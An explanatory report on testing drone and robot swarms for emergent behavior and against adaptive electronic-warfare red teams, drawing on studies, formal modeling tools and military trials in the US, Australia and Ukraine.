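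Vega and Nowzari call it nominal emergence when the parts follow instructions or outside forces without responding to one another, and weak emergence when each part's movement depends on the others. In what they call strong emergence, the group's behavior can't be reduced to its parts. They conclude that the label depends on how much the observer knows about the inner workings. Some of the researchers they cite disagree. One view is that only the scope and resolution of the observation matter. Another is that an emergent phenomenon would occur whatever the observer knew, and that surprise alone doesn't make a behavior emergent.

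Testers can avoid most of this dispute by asking two separate questions. The first is whether the behavior came from interactions among the drones, which testers can check by changing those interactions. The second is whether anyone expected the behavior, which they can check against predictions written before the run.

| Kind of group behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended | Drones spread out to cover a crashed teammate's area |
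| Known but unwanted | Drones get in one another's way at launch |
| Unforeseen | Drones searching separate areas all gather over one field |

Testers need to separate ordinary software faults from problems that arise when drones interact. A drone that confuses feet with meters will fly at the wrong height even when it is alone, but two drones can block each other indefinitely because each correctly gives way to the other. To tell the difference, testers can feed each drone's recorded inputs into a copy of its software. If a copy issues a command that violates its design, that drone has a fault. If every command fits the design, the cause is probably the interaction between the drones. One incident can involve both, such as when a faulty drone reports the wrong position and its teammates respond correctly to that report.

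### Launch congestion in OFFSET

Raytheon BBN's team expected congestion at OFFSET's final experiment, where it hoped to launch 240 vehicles from a zone that DARPA had deliberately kept small. Satellite positioning could be off by up to 5 meters, so the vehicles needed space between them. The zone first planned at Fort Campbell measured about 37 by 41 meters, which left room for only 206 vehicles at the team's minimum safety distances.

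Hovering until a route opens is sensible for one blocked drone, but when many drones do it at once, they can block each other and drain their batteries before they reach their targets.

Brown and Adams simulated 60 drones inspecting 12 buildings, with five drones at each. They varied the spacing from 2 to 5 meters and launched the drones all at once or in two, three, four or six waves, 90 seconds apart. They ran 800 trials with two sets of buildings at Joint Base Lewis-McChord. In another 800 at Fort Campbell, they also compared a square launch grid with a hexagonal one. The table shows total blocked time, which is the sum of the time each drone was stuck.

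| Mission | Effect of launching in waves | Effect of spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-McChord, first set of buildings | Lowest with two waves | Lowest at 5 meters |
| Lewis-McChord, second set | Fell up to three waves, then leveled off | Lower at 4 and 5 meters than at 2 and 3 |
| Fort Campbell | Lower with three waves than with one or six | Lower at 4 and 5 meters than at 2 and 3 |

Most of the blocking happened in or near the launch zone as the drones took off. With the first set of buildings, new blocks stopped after the sixth minute in the best arrangement (two waves at 5 meters) but continued for 18 minutes in the worst (a single wave at 2 meters). At Fort Campbell, blocking increased again between minutes 14 and 19, when drones were coming back to land.

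The hexagonal grid put the rows about 13% closer together but led to more blocks and more blocked time. The team had expected it to save space without adding congestion. The number of waves also had different effects on two similar missions. Brown and Adams suspected that the buildings chosen for the first set, including two on opposite sides of one street, had created bottlenecks. A launch plan that works for one mission may therefore need new tests for the next.

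Counting blocks could have led the team to the wrong plan. At Fort Campbell, 2-meter spacing produced the fewest blocks but also some of the longest blocked times. Fewer blocks can waste more flying time if each one lasts longer. For example, ten drones each stuck once for ten minutes would lose 100 minutes over ten blocks, while 60 drones each stuck twice for ten seconds would lose only 20 minutes over 120 blocks.

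The study compared launch arrangements, not routing methods. Each drone planned its own route on board, and the waves always went to the farthest buildings first. Brown and Adams suggested giving drones random waiting times on the ground but did not test this.

They also did not test lost links. The drones learned one another's positions through a base station, so an outage could make a drone wait for a teammate that had already left or fail to detect one in its way. In the second case, the drone would record fewer blocks while running a higher risk of collision. A launch test with lost links therefore needs to measure the true distances between drones as well as the blocked time.

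### Writing down what should happen

Before a run, testers should write down what they expect the group to do. *Autonomics* (2019) argues that capturing unexpected behavior automatically appears impossible without an adequate definition of "unexpected."

Vega and Nowzari define group behaviors by ranges of measurable quantities. Their test for circling requires the average speed to be above zero and the following score to be zero:

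circle score = (farthest distance from center − nearest distance) / nearest distance

A test for circling needs some tolerance because real drones won't all stay exactly the same distance from the center. If the nearest drone is 100 meters from the center and the farthest is 110, the score is 0.1. Testers could set a limit of 0.2 and have software flag any group that circles when its mission doesn't call for it. They can set similar ranges for dispersion, repeated tasks and the age of each drone's information. The ranges should differ for working links, lost links and the minutes after reconnection, because behavior that is normal in one condition may be a warning sign in another.

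### Searching in simulation

A simple rule can produce very different group behaviors. In *Indirect Swarm Control* (2023), Vega, Mattson and colleagues simulated robots that moved at constant speed, turning one way if they saw another robot and the other way if they didn't. Depending on the conditions, the robots formed a stable circle, a pulsing circle, a circle that repeatedly collapsed and re-formed, an ellipse or a disorganized group, or they split into separate groups.

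The conditions included the number of robots, their speed and turning rate, and the range and width of their view. One sufficient condition for a perfect circle to persist is that

width of view = 360° / number of robots

provided the robots can also turn tightly enough for their viewing range. Six robots would need a 60-degree view and 12 would need 30 degrees. A team that loses members can therefore move out of the conditions that made its behavior predictable, even though every remaining robot still follows the same rule.

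The researchers tested ranges of these conditions and mapped the results. The pulsing and collapsing circles did not appear on their maps because these patterns occurred only from very specific starting positions. A search for unexpected behavior should therefore vary where the drones start and when the links fail, as well as the software settings.

Testers cannot watch thousands of runs, so they need a way to select the odd ones. They can calculate several measures for each run, put them on a common scale and see how far the run is from its nearest neighbors. They then watch recordings of the most isolated runs. An automated novelty search uses earlier results to look for behaviors unlike those already found. But a problem that appears in every run will not look unusual, so testers also need to compare the runs with their written expectations.

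### Listing every sequence of events

Testers can also look for unexpected behavior before they have a working simulation. In Monterey Phoenix, a modeling tool that the US Navy developed, the modeler describes what each participant can do and which events must come before others. The tool then generates every permitted sequence of events up to a chosen "scope", which limits how many times a repeated part can occur.

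Revill (2016), in *UAV Swarm Behavior Modeling for Early Exposure of Failure Modes*, used it to study search-and-rescue drones. He modeled seven failures, including the loss of the ground link, the payload link and satellite navigation. Some sequences in the low-fuel model surprised him. In these, a drone with just enough fuel left to return found a new target and began to track it. The Naval Postgraduate School's published version produces eight sequences at scope 1, and the sixth is the unexpected one.

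*Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017) lists possible rules for this case. The drone could send the target's last known location to the operator and keep flying home, or ask for permission to track it. Neither rule works as written when the drone has no link to the operator. A rule for communication-denied environments would have to specify whether the drone stores the location until it lands, passes it to a teammate or stays with the target.

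The unexpected behavior was useful because it exposed a gap in the drone's instructions, but a single drone could produce it. Revill left modeling the messages between drones for later work. Testers could extend the method to teams by adding events such as "message lost", "group splits" and "link returns", then looking for sequences in which two drones hold the same permission to strike.

The number of sequences and the time needed to generate them can grow quickly with scope. Generating them for one Naval Postgraduate School model, *Swarm UAV*, takes less than a second at scope 1, about 2.2 seconds at scope 2 and about 21 seconds at scope 3. If the time kept growing by the same factor as it did from scope 2 to scope 3, scope 5 would take about half an hour.

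Users of the tool rely on the "small scope hypothesis" that small examples expose most flaws. Revill cites earlier work by Giammarco in which raising a model's scope from 3 to 20 revealed no new behaviors. The hypothesis is reasonable for finding a missing instruction, but a model with three drones could easily miss a launch jam that only happens with 60.

The tool also can't generate events that the modeler left out. During a 2010 exercise, a sea hawk attacked and disabled a small drone. Revill notes that a model might need to include wildlife as a separate participant to reveal such an encounter.

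### Looking for order in flight paths

When drones begin to move together, fewer numbers can describe their movement. Describing the positions and velocities of 50 independent drones in three dimensions takes 300 numbers. If all 50 fly at the same velocity, 156 are enough: three for the group's center, three for its velocity and 150 for the drones' positions relative to the center.

Faruque and Ahmed (2024), in *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition*, used this idea to detect order in recorded movement. Their method breaks the recording into patterns and ranks them by how much of the movement each one explains. The ranked curve bends sharply if the movement is ordered, because a few patterns explain most of it, and is nearly straight if the movement is random, because many patterns have similar importance.

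They tested eight measures on 275 simulated runs, each with 50 agents and 500 time steps. The most promising was the angle at the bend, which was about 180 degrees for pure noise, roughly 150 and 120 degrees for two kinds of partly random movement, and smaller for more ordered groups. They also tried the method on a 41-frame phone video of 18 birds. The flock fell between the two kinds of partly random movement.

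Short recordings make order harder to distinguish from chance. After scaling, the strengths of the patterns in pure noise should fall approximately between

1 − √(rows / columns) and 1 + √(rows / columns)

where each agent contributes two rows, one for each coordinate, and each time step is a column. The range is 0.55 to 1.45 for the simulated runs but 0.06 to 1.94 for the birds. Testers therefore need long recordings, and they should compare runs with the same number of drones and time steps.

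The method could help testers notice when drones that should be searching separately start moving together. It can't distinguish between drones that are communicating, following the same preset route or drifting in the same wind. Rearranging the time steps also leaves the result unchanged, so the method can miss a problem that depends on the order of events. Faruque and Ahmed found no universal threshold, so testers should calibrate the method on normal flights and treat an unusual score as a reason to examine the run.

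### From simulation to real robots

Unexpected behavior in simulation may come from the simulator, so testers should try to reproduce it in a more detailed simulation and then on real robots. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues did this at the University of Bristol with five robots that carried items in a model cloakroom. The robots moved at random inside an area 3.7 meters square until they found a carrier, then delivered it.

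The safety requirement was to keep the fire exit clear. No robot was allowed in a red zone beside the exit, and no more than one was allowed in the amber buffer around it. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a coarse simulation, ten in a detailed simulation with realistic physics and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The robots broke the requirement in both simulations and in the trials with real robots.

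| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The agreement is good evidence that the violation was real and not a simulator error. It is much weaker evidence about how often the robots would break the rule, because the real ones crowded the amber zone for four times as long as the simulated ones. Five physical trials are also a small sample, and the tracking cameras sometimes failed to detect the robots, once for 22.8 seconds.

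Abeywickrama and colleagues treat the violation as emergent, but a single robot wandering at random could also enter the red zone. Trials with one robot would have shown how much the group contributed to the violation. The coarse simulation also revealed a problem that depends more clearly on the group. The robots spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than working, and could eventually get stuck doing nothing else.

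*AERoS* (2023), an earlier paper from the Bristol group by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, describes a process for assuring the safety of emergent behavior. The process has six stages: define what needs assurance, set safety requirements, decide what data to collect, design the behavior, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces evidence for a written safety argument, and developers can return to earlier stages when they find a problem. Before deployment, they also log how real behavior might differ from the tests.

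AERoS is useful for drone teams because it sets requirements for the whole group, including when some members can't communicate. In the cloakroom example, fewer than 10% of the robots must be stationary outside the delivery area. If communication fails completely in 10% of the robots, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. A jamming trial would also need requirements for outages that affect half or all of the team.

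Some of the example limits would be very hard to test. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in serious collisions when 10% of the robots lose communication. If collisions were independent, testers would need to observe nearly eight million serious collisions in each condition to distinguish that increase from chance. In the five-robot study, one stationary robot was 20% of the group, so the 10% limit allowed no stationary robots. The 2023 paper also acknowledges that it does not include a worked example of the whole process.

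### When a search finds nothing

A finding of no unexpected behavior means little unless the report describes how testers searched for it. For example, ten thousand runs that all use 12 drones and independent message loss reveal little about a team of 30 or about long outages. The report should list the team sizes, starting positions and link patterns that testers tried, the measures they monitored, and how many recordings people watched. At least some of the viewers should come from outside the development team, because developers may have become used to odd behavior.

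Testers can measure how well a search finds problems by having someone secretly plant known ones in the software or the recordings. If the searchers find six of ten, they would probably miss about 40% of similar problems. This result doesn't measure how well they would find kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant, so even a thorough search supports only a claim about the conditions and behaviors it covered.

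### What to do after a surprise

Testers should save every drone's log before anyone restarts or updates the drone. They also need the logs from the test equipment, the software versions and settings, the operator's commands, the weather, and any video. Witnesses should write down what they saw before they discuss it. The testers can then check whether a late simulated event or another equipment fault caused the behavior.

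Next, testers replay the run in simulation, including the operator's commands and the messages each drone received. If the behavior does not recur, the simulation may lack something that mattered, such as wind or a hostile marker. If it does, they can change one factor at a time.

Suppose 12 drones are searching separate areas when a burst of message loss begins, and they all gather over one empty field. The table shows invented results from 20 simulated runs of each version.

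| Version | Runs in which the drones gather |
|---|---|
| Original conditions | 16 |
| No wind | 15 |
| No lost messages | 0 |
| Same share of messages lost, but scattered | 1 |
| Six drones, original burst | 14 |
| Three drones, original burst | 9 |
| Two drones, original burst | 0 |

Wind makes little difference, but the burst matters. Three drones are enough to reproduce the problem, so engineers can study three instead of 12. They can also shorten the burst and restore individual messages to find the smallest pattern of loss that still causes the gathering. Two drones didn't show the behavior in 20 runs, but they aren't necessarily safe, because its true rate could still be as high as 14%.

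Testers can miss a cause if they change only one factor at a time. If either wind or lost messages can make the drones gather, removing only one will not stop them, so testers should also try removing both. They should test several team sizes too, because some group behaviors appear only within a narrow range. They should also run each version enough times to catch behaviors that occur only occasionally. If a behavior occurs in 20% of runs, five runs have about a one-in-three chance of missing it, and 14 runs have about a 95% chance of showing it at least once.

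Finally, testers decide whether the behavior is harmful by comparing runs with and without it. They check whether the drones found fewer targets, flew too close together or exceeded a limit. Whether it is harmful can depend on the mission. Revill's low-fuel drone might crash if it stayed with a new target, but he argued that losing a drone could be worthwhile if its tracking helped save someone's life.

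If the behavior is harmful, developers can change the software or forbid the conditions that cause it. Testers should then repeat the original scenario and similar ones, since a fix that helps in one case can make another worse. In Brown and Adams's simulations, for example, launching in two waves reduced congestion, but using too many waves sometimes increased it. If the behavior is harmless or useful, testers should add it to the written expectations, along with the conditions in which they observed it.

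## Testing against an opponent who attacks the links

Random searches and planted faults can expose weaknesses in a drone team, but an enemy will look for them deliberately. A fixed jamming script doesn't imitate this, because testers decide before the run which links will fail and when, regardless of what the drones do. A red team is a group of testers who act as the enemy by watching the drones, working out what the drones depend on, and changing their method between runs.

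Suppose a drone team can handle nine of ten interference patterns but fails under the other one. If testers pick a pattern at random for each run, the team fails in about 2 of 20 runs. A red team that tries a new pattern each time needs an average of 5.5 runs to find the one that defeats the team. It can then repeat that pattern for the rest of the 20 runs, so the drones fail in an average of 15.5 of them. The success rate of the same software drops from 90% to about 22%.

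Because the red team learns, its runs are not independent, and the earlier formula for clean records doesn't apply to them. Fifty-nine clean runs are weak evidence if the red team ran out of ideas after ten. Counting each red team as one trial is safer. If five independent red teams all fail to find a working method, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a similar sixth team would succeed is still 45%. Scripts remain useful for comparing software versions because testers can repeat them exactly.

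### What the opponent can do

| Pressure | Effect on the drones | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking links | Messages arrive late or not at all | Tasks completed, and the age of each drone's information |
| False navigation signals | A drone calculates the wrong position | The position error, and how long the drone takes to detect it |
| False or replayed messages | Drones act on invented or outdated reports | How many drones accept the message, and what they do next |
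| Listening to the team's own transmissions | The opponent learns where the drones are | How long the opponent can track them, and how accurately |

A replayed message was genuine when a teammate first sent it, so a drone that checks only the sender will accept it. The drone also has to check that the message is recent. Testers can insert a false message through the test software to see how the team responds, without having to work out how to transmit it.

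A defense against one kind of attack can make the drones more vulnerable to another. Sending every message twice helps against scattered losses, but it gives a listening opponent twice as many transmissions to detect. A red team that only blocks links might call this change an improvement, so testers should repeat the other attacks after every fix.

### From simulated effects to free play

A campaign should start where mistakes are cheap and become more realistic in stages.

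1. **Agree on the rules.** Testers write down what the red team may attack, who can stop a run, and which links are off limits. The pilots' control links, the safety radios and the network that runs the test should all be off limits. Otherwise the red team could win by disrupting test equipment that no enemy will ever face.
2. **Simulate the effects.** The radios work normally while software deletes or alters what the autonomy receives, as CODE's White Force Network did. The red team chooses what to change and can try many ideas in a day.
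3. **Test the radios by cable or in a shielded room.** Cables carry the signals between real radios, and adjustable components weaken them to imitate distance. A shielded room does a similar job for radios with antennas. Testers can then measure how long the radios take to find one another after interference, which deleting messages can't show. But the drones aren't flying, so the effects of terrain and moving antennas are missing.
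4. **Transmit on a permitted range.** The red team first follows a fixed plan, so that testers can check how far the interference reaches and whether the safety links keep working.
5. **Allow free play.** The red team and the drones' operators choose their own moves within the rules.

Free play is the most realistic stage and the hardest to repeat. When a failure occurs in free play, testers should recreate it at an earlier stage, where they can change one factor at a time.

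### Why real jamming is restricted

Interference can spread beyond the test range. GPS signals are easy to disrupt because they are weak by the time they reach a receiver, and an airliner at an altitude of 10 kilometers has a clear line of sight to the ground as far as 350 kilometers away. Albon reports that tests interfering with GPS or communications need approval under the rules of the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

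A fatal crash has increased concern about these tests. On May 14, 2026, an air ambulance hit a ridge in the mountains of New Mexico, killing all four people on board, while the military was jamming GPS from White Sands Missile Range. Federal investigators found that the jamming had disrupted the plane's GPS (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*). The military had warned pilots to expect jamming, and experts told Funk that the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation or by sight. Investigators have not yet determined the cause of the crash.

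Warnings have also failed in other tests. In *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026), Lisa Dyer, who heads the industry group, described reports in an aviation safety database of tests conducted without a notice. Her group has recommended finding a larger range than White Sands. Responsible Statecraft describes incidents in which civilian aircraft lost navigation during military tests, and pilots declared an emergency in five of them.

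Free play makes warnings to pilots harder to write because the red team wants to choose its moves during the run. Testers can agree on the largest area, the longest period and the strongest interference allowed, warn pilots about those limits, and let the red team choose within them. Air traffic controllers also need a direct line to someone who can stop the transmission immediately.

US law limits who can jam drones in a test. FCC (2026), a ruling from the communications regulator, confirms that the ban on jamming does not apply to the federal government. It also says that parties testing counter-drone jammers under an experimental authorization do not break the ban, to the extent that they control both the jammer and the drone. A contest in which one company jams another's drones might therefore need a different legal basis, such as federal oversight.

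Even the military is short of space to fly drones and jam signals. Frank Donovan, a US commander quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), described a base where flying a drone across a civilian road requires special approval and a halt to traffic. Army special warfare trainers have asked regulators to enlarge the areas where they can jam GPS and cellular signals, according to Defense One's *Special operators seek larger ranges for electronic warfare and drone development* (2025).

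A simulated opponent avoids these problems, but it can only produce effects that someone has programmed into it. Virtual drones also make it hard to test whether an opponent can find the team by listening for its radio signals. With six real drones and 24 virtual ones, a listener would detect six aircraft and a ground station instead of 30 aircraft.

Tests with real jammers can still be unrealistic. A 2021 National Academies report, quoted by Albon, found that most tests used old threat systems that could not adapt as modern ones do. The Department of War's electronic warfare directive calls for representative threats in large exercises, on live ranges and in virtual environments.

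### Four measures for an adaptive opponent

**Performance against opponent effort.** Testers can report the drone team's performance at several levels of opponent effort, measured in hours of preparation, number of people or cost of equipment. A single score under jamming doesn't show how hard the opponent had to work. The figures below are invented.

| Red team's preparation | Targets found by team A | Targets found by team B |
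|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 85% |
| One day | 90% | 80% |
| One week | 40% | 75% |
| One month | 20% | 60% |

A trial that gave the red team only a day would favor team A, but team B would be a better choice against an enemy with time to prepare.

To measure how long a red team takes to find a working attack method, testers first have to define "working". If the drones fail 10% of runs even without an attack, a red team that makes 20 useless attempts has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. Testers could count a method as working only if the drones fail in at least three of five repeat runs, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

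Test results also have to include red teams that find nothing. Suppose five teams have 40 hours each, and three of them succeed after 6, 15 and 30 hours. Their average is 17 hours, but this makes the drones look easier to defeat than they are because it leaves out the two teams that failed. The median for all five teams is 30 hours.

**Time to recover.** Recovery time runs from the start of the attack until the drones' performance returns to a set level. Testers should record whether the attack was still going on, because drones that recover only when the jamming stops have not overcome it. If every change of method disrupts the drones again, then

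share of time working = (time between changes − recovery time) / time between changes

Drones that need four minutes to recover each time the opponent changes its method of attacking the links work 60% of the time if it changes every ten minutes, 20% if it changes every five, and never if it changes every four.

To check whether a fix holds, testers should first repeat the original attack. The U.S. Army says it can recreate the exact radio environment from a customer's previous visit to Yuma Proving Ground. Passing the repeat test shows only that the fix stops the old method, so the red team then needs time to look for a new one. If the first method took ten hours to find and a variation that defeats the fix takes one hour, the fix has achieved little.

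### How much the red team should know

A red team with the drones' design documents and source code will find more faults in the time available, but it may overstate the threat, because a real enemy might never get that material. A red team that starts with no knowledge of the drones will probably understate the threat, because it may have only two weeks on a range, while an enemy can study the drones for months or years, perhaps including some that have crashed on its side of the front.

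Suppose a red team needs 3 hours to find a working attack with full documents, 20 with a captured drone and 60 with only what it can observe. Giving the team full documents is best for finding faults, because it gets 20 times as much done per hour on the range as it would by observation alone. The captured drone is probably the fairest assumption for estimating the danger in a long war. Testers should publish all three times, since a large gap between the times with full documents and with observation alone shows how much the drones' safety depends on secrecy.

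People can't forget what they have read, so testers need either a separate red team for each level of knowledge or a single team that starts with no knowledge of the system and gets more information later. They should also record what knowledge each attack required, because a fault that anyone can find by watching the drones is more urgent than one that requires the source code to find.

As with other test scenarios, testers should keep the red team's plan secret from the drones' developers.

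### The Alaska trial

In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, chose four companies for Artemis, a project to test long-range attack drones under electronic warfare and without satellite navigation (DIU, *Four Companies Selected To Provide Long-Range, One-Way Unmanned Platforms Prototypes for Evaluation*, 2025).

Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, wanted to hold it in Ukraine, but getting Pentagon approval wasn't feasible. DIU instead used a remote range near Fort Wainwright, Alaska, for four days in late June. Five companies brought drones and radios, and soldiers from the 11th Airborne Division did the jamming. Albon reports that most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory.

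Both sides adapted. DIU wanted companies to fix their systems overnight and return the next day. The soldiers' equipment was mostly more than 20 years old and designed for Iraq and Afghanistan, and on the first day it had less effect than DIU had hoped. The soldiers did better by the end of the second day, partly because the tests moved from jamming control links to jamming satellite navigation.

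Defense News (2025) reports that neither of the two Artemis drones in Alaska performed well under electronic warfare. On the second day, a drone made by AV repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and crashed into a hill. Another, made by Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. By the end, both companies' drones were getting closer to their targets. Emeneker said it was too early to explain the failures because jamming and software bugs can interact in complicated ways.

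When the drone software and the jamming method both change between days, daily scores can hide the effect of each change. Testers can separate the effects by keeping the old versions and testing every combination of old and new. The table shows invented target hit rates.

| | First day's jamming | Second day's jamming |
|---|---|---|
| First day's software | 50% | 20% |
| Second day's software | 80% | 50% |

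The new software raised the hit rate by 30 percentage points against either jamming method, and the new jamming method cut it by 30 points with either software version. Because these effects cancelled out, the daily result was 50% both times, and someone who saw only those results would conclude that nothing had improved.

The Alaska results are good evidence that prototypes that look ready in a laboratory can struggle under even outdated jamming. They provide no evidence about collaboration, because the reported failures involved individual drones searching for their own targets.

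### Progress since Alaska

Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion completes Artemis programme, delivering long-range strike drone with 1,000-mile reach* reports that US government evaluators have since approved Auterion's Artemis drone after test flights in Ukraine with and without GPS. The flights are a useful comparison for a single drone's navigation, but they don't test links between drones.

DIU also set up a Range Strike Group to find new test sites and simplify approvals. In August 2026, the Army opened four US ranges to companies, including those with no government contract. It also announced a test event at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in the week of September 13 that would imitate Ukraine's electronic warfare conditions (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). The Army expected to repeat the event every quarter. In October, it added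 two sites in Indiana (Brest, *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana*, 2026).

These ranges burden their neighbors. Brewer (2026) reports in *Camp Grayling to test combat drones. Towns, hunters fear impact on area* that drone testing closed part of the Michigan camp from November 7 to 22, including the opening of the firearm deer season, and that local businesses feared losing trade.

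Companies might also red-team one another. CBS News' *Army looking into using 2 U.S. ranges for testing* (2026) describes an Army plan to have drone makers and counter-drone companies work against each other on the same range. A company that profits from defeating drones has a strong reason to keep looking for weaknesses, although it may hide its best method from competitors.

The largest published results come from the Drone Dominance Program, a DIU-run Pentagon competition for small attack drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026) describes plans for unscripted missions under continuous electronic warfare against control links and satellite navigation. Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that military operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. All 11 types tested at long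 range reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24% of drones in the first round had reached 10 kilometers.

That is a large improvement in range, and an average of about 80 sorties per type is far more than in most trials. But Harper's reported results don't separate flights with jamming from flights without it, or show whether the jammers changed their methods. The rules also allowed drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt, so a drone could do well without making any decisions for itself.

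### The AUKUS trial in Australia

Australia, Britain and the United States, partners in the AUKUS defense pact, tested robotic ground vehicles at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia from September 4 to October 5, 2023. The trial was called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment, or TORVICE. Janes (2024) lists two Viking vehicles from Britain, and a Jeep and two Ford Raptors from the United States.

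In one trial, Australian scientists attacked robotic vehicles with electronic warfare, lasers and navigation interference. They tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and preserve their network (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). The vehicles were unarmed and represented missile launchers and other ground robots. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), the trial aimed to identify and resolve vulnerabilities.

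One country attacked vehicles supplied by the other two, which was a good arrangement because the attackers had less reason to protect the designs. Measuring both mission success and connectivity was also sensible, since a vehicle can finish its job after losing contact. The Australian announcement called the trial a success but did not report how many missions the vehicles completed, how long the network lasted or what vulnerabilities the scientists found.

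It is also unclear how freely the attackers could adapt. Kimberly Sablon, a US defense official, said that the partners had performed "rigorous red teaming", but this may refer to an earlier trial in Britain that Sablon had just mentioned. The results also may not apply to drones, because a ground vehicle that loses track of its position can stop and wait, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying.

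### Evidence from Ukraine

Ukraine invites foreign companies to test weapons in wartime conditions, according to Euromaidan Press' *Co-built and tested with Ukraine, Shahed-like American drone readies for mass production* (2025). Ukraine also has dedicated test sites. CSIS's *Closing the Loop* describes Iron Range, which gives manufacturers quick feedback during design, and the "Donetsk Zone", which imitates the terrain and craters of the front.

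In Clear Horizon, an exercise in Florida, special forces flew simulated drone attacks against counter-drone units, according to UNITED24 Media. US officials have also judged promising technologies by their performance in Ukraine "instead of internal department testing and evaluation", according to Brigadier General Matt Ross, quoted in Small Wars Journal.

In Ukraine, drones face an opponent who is trying to win and keeps changing methods. But nobody can repeat an engagement with the jamming switched off, and the drones' users may not know what the enemy tried. Attack drones also don't come back, so any record of what their software did after losing contact is usually destroyed with them. Testers can get some of this information on a range by giving a red team the interference patterns seen in the war and letting it develop them against drones that store their logs and land afterward.
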